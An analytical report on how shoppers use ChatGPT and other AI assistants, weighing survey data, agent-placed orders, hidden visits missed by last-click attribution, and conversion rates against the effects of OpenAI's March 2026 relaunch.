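Salesforce forecast $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales for the week, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). This is a much broader measure than sales that began in ChatGPT. Adobe put all US online spending for those five days at $48.6 billion, so the forecast must include sales well beyond the United States. It also covers retailers' own AI assistants.

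No large retailer seems to have published its holiday sales from ChatGPT. The most specific retailer figures still come from Walmart's earlier trial of selling inside the chat.

### Researching with AI and buying with it

Far more people report using AI for shopping in surveys than the visit counts suggest. L.E.K. (2026), a consulting firm, asked 19,122 consumers what they had used to research, compare or decide on purchases in the previous three months. About 30% said they had used an AI tool. The question covers any use "at any point", so someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as someone who relies on it every week.

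Surveys that ask about plans report higher figures. In September 2026, 69% of US consumers surveyed by the marketing company Impact said they intended to use AI in their holiday shopping, mainly to find deals, compare prices and summarize promotions, according to EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026). Shopify's *2026 Global Holiday Retail Report* (2026), which drew on 18,000 consumers in nine markets, also found people using AI to widen their options before choosing a product.

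More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). That count excludes the much larger number of orders in which a person clicked a link and paid. ChatGPT's share of the agent orders was probably small, too. The fraud-prevention company Forter found that Meta's Muse placed 53% of AI agent orders, Agile Brand Guide reported.

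This fits Forrester's March survey, in which regular users of AI tools were least likely to use them to complete purchases. Shoppers seem comfortable taking advice from a chatbot and then paying the shop directly, which is how the relaunched ChatGPT works.

### What the visit counts miss

If someone asks ChatGPT for a clamp-on lamp, then searches Google for a model it recommends and clicks through to a shop, the shop's records will show a visit from search. Most shops use last-click attribution, which credits a sale to the last link the customer followed, so ChatGPT gets no credit even if its recommendation was the reason for the purchase.

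*Straight to the Product* (2026) found that 89% of store visits that followed an assistant's recommendation showed no sign of the assistant's link, so link counts include only about one in nine of these visits. But some of these shoppers would have gone to the store anyway. Link counts include about one in five of the visits that would not have happened without the recommendation.

The second ratio is better for correcting the totals. Multiplying Kaiser and Schulze's figure of under 0.2% of visits by five gives less than 1%. This correction is rough because the two studies cover different shoppers and dates. Still, it suggests that in mid-2025 ChatGPT was a minor source of customers for most shops, even after allowing for hidden visits.

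*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) found the same pattern with a different method. With users' permission, the study matched their conversations in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their web browsing. Among users who had shown no recent interest in a brand, the share who searched for it on Google rose by 4.3 percentage points after an assistant recommended it. The share who visited the brand's website rose by 2.4 points, and the share who visited its pages at retailers rose by 1 point.

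The recommendation may not have caused all of that increase, because people who ask about headphones are already thinking about headphones. The researchers also checked brands that an assistant had mentioned only in passing. Searches for those brands rose by 1.8 points and visits to their websites by 1.1. Subtracting these leaves 2.5 and 1.3 points as a more cautious estimate of what a recommendation adds. Iannelli and Ai could not see purchases. They work for Scrunch AI, which helps brands appear in AI answers.

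The usual figures miss these hidden visits and so understate ChatGPT's influence, though the high conversion rates may overstate it. Someone who clicks through after a long conversation has often already decided to buy, and might have bought the same product without ChatGPT.

The conversion rate can rise even if sales don't. Suppose 100 people each visit Shop B four times before deciding, and 20 of them buy. That is 20 purchases from 400 visits, a rate of 5%. If the same people do their research in ChatGPT and visit the shop once, the rate is 20%, but Shop B still sells 20 lamps. Shopify calls this "journey compression" and presents it as a benefit to merchants. It saves shoppers time, but the merchant gains only if some of the buyers would otherwise have bought elsewhere or not at all.

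Growth in visits from ChatGPT to shops could come from more people using ChatGPT rather than from better product listings. If the number of users rises by half and each clicks as often as before, visits also rise by half. Separating the two effects would require figures for visits per user or per shopping question, which neither OpenAI nor the companies that measure retail traffic seem to publish.

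### Whether any of this comes from the March changes

None of the published data isolate the effect of the relaunch. Shopify's 50% figure covers the first quarter of 2026, and only the last seven days of that quarter came after 24 March. Shopify says the advantage held throughout the quarter.

Adobe's series covers a longer period. The figure for the 2025 season comes from a separate Adobe analysis.

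| Period | Conversion of AI visits compared with other visits |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 38% worse |
| November and December 2025 | 31% better |
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 17% better |
| March 2026 | 42% better |
| September 2026 | 90% better |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% better |

AI visitors overtook other visitors before the relaunch and kept improving afterward. The relaunch may have helped, but so may several other changes. OpenAI updated its most-used model in June, ChatGPT began drawing much more heavily on product feeds in July, and competing assistants improved. Cyber Monday is also unusual because discounts make nearly every visitor more likely to buy.

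Growth in AI visits to Shopify stores slowed after the relaunch. Visits were more than eight times the previous year's level in the first quarter of 2026 and about three times in the second, according to Search Engine Land's *Shopify*. ChatGPT first showed shopping results on 28 April 2025, so the second quarter is being compared with a higher base. The slowdown is therefore not evidence that the new design failed.

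Better product data, one of the aims of the March update, may lead to more sales. In Shopify's second-quarter data, AI searches that used Shopify Catalog converted twice as well as those that used data scraped from web pages, and about 80% better than organic search, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Credits AI for 34% Revenue Growth in Q2 2026*. These figures imply that AI searches using scraped data converted about 10% worse than organic search. If so, the advantage of AI visitors depends heavily on accurate listings.

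But Shopify promotes its Catalog to merchants, and the products in it may differ from those assistants find by scraping. Shopify was also supplying Catalog data to ChatGPT before 24 March, so the comparison shows a possible benefit of good data rather than of the relaunch.

OpenAI announced the update for all four individual plans in the same week. It has not published a comparison with a random group of users kept on the old version, which would have directly measured the update's effect on how many users went on to buy.
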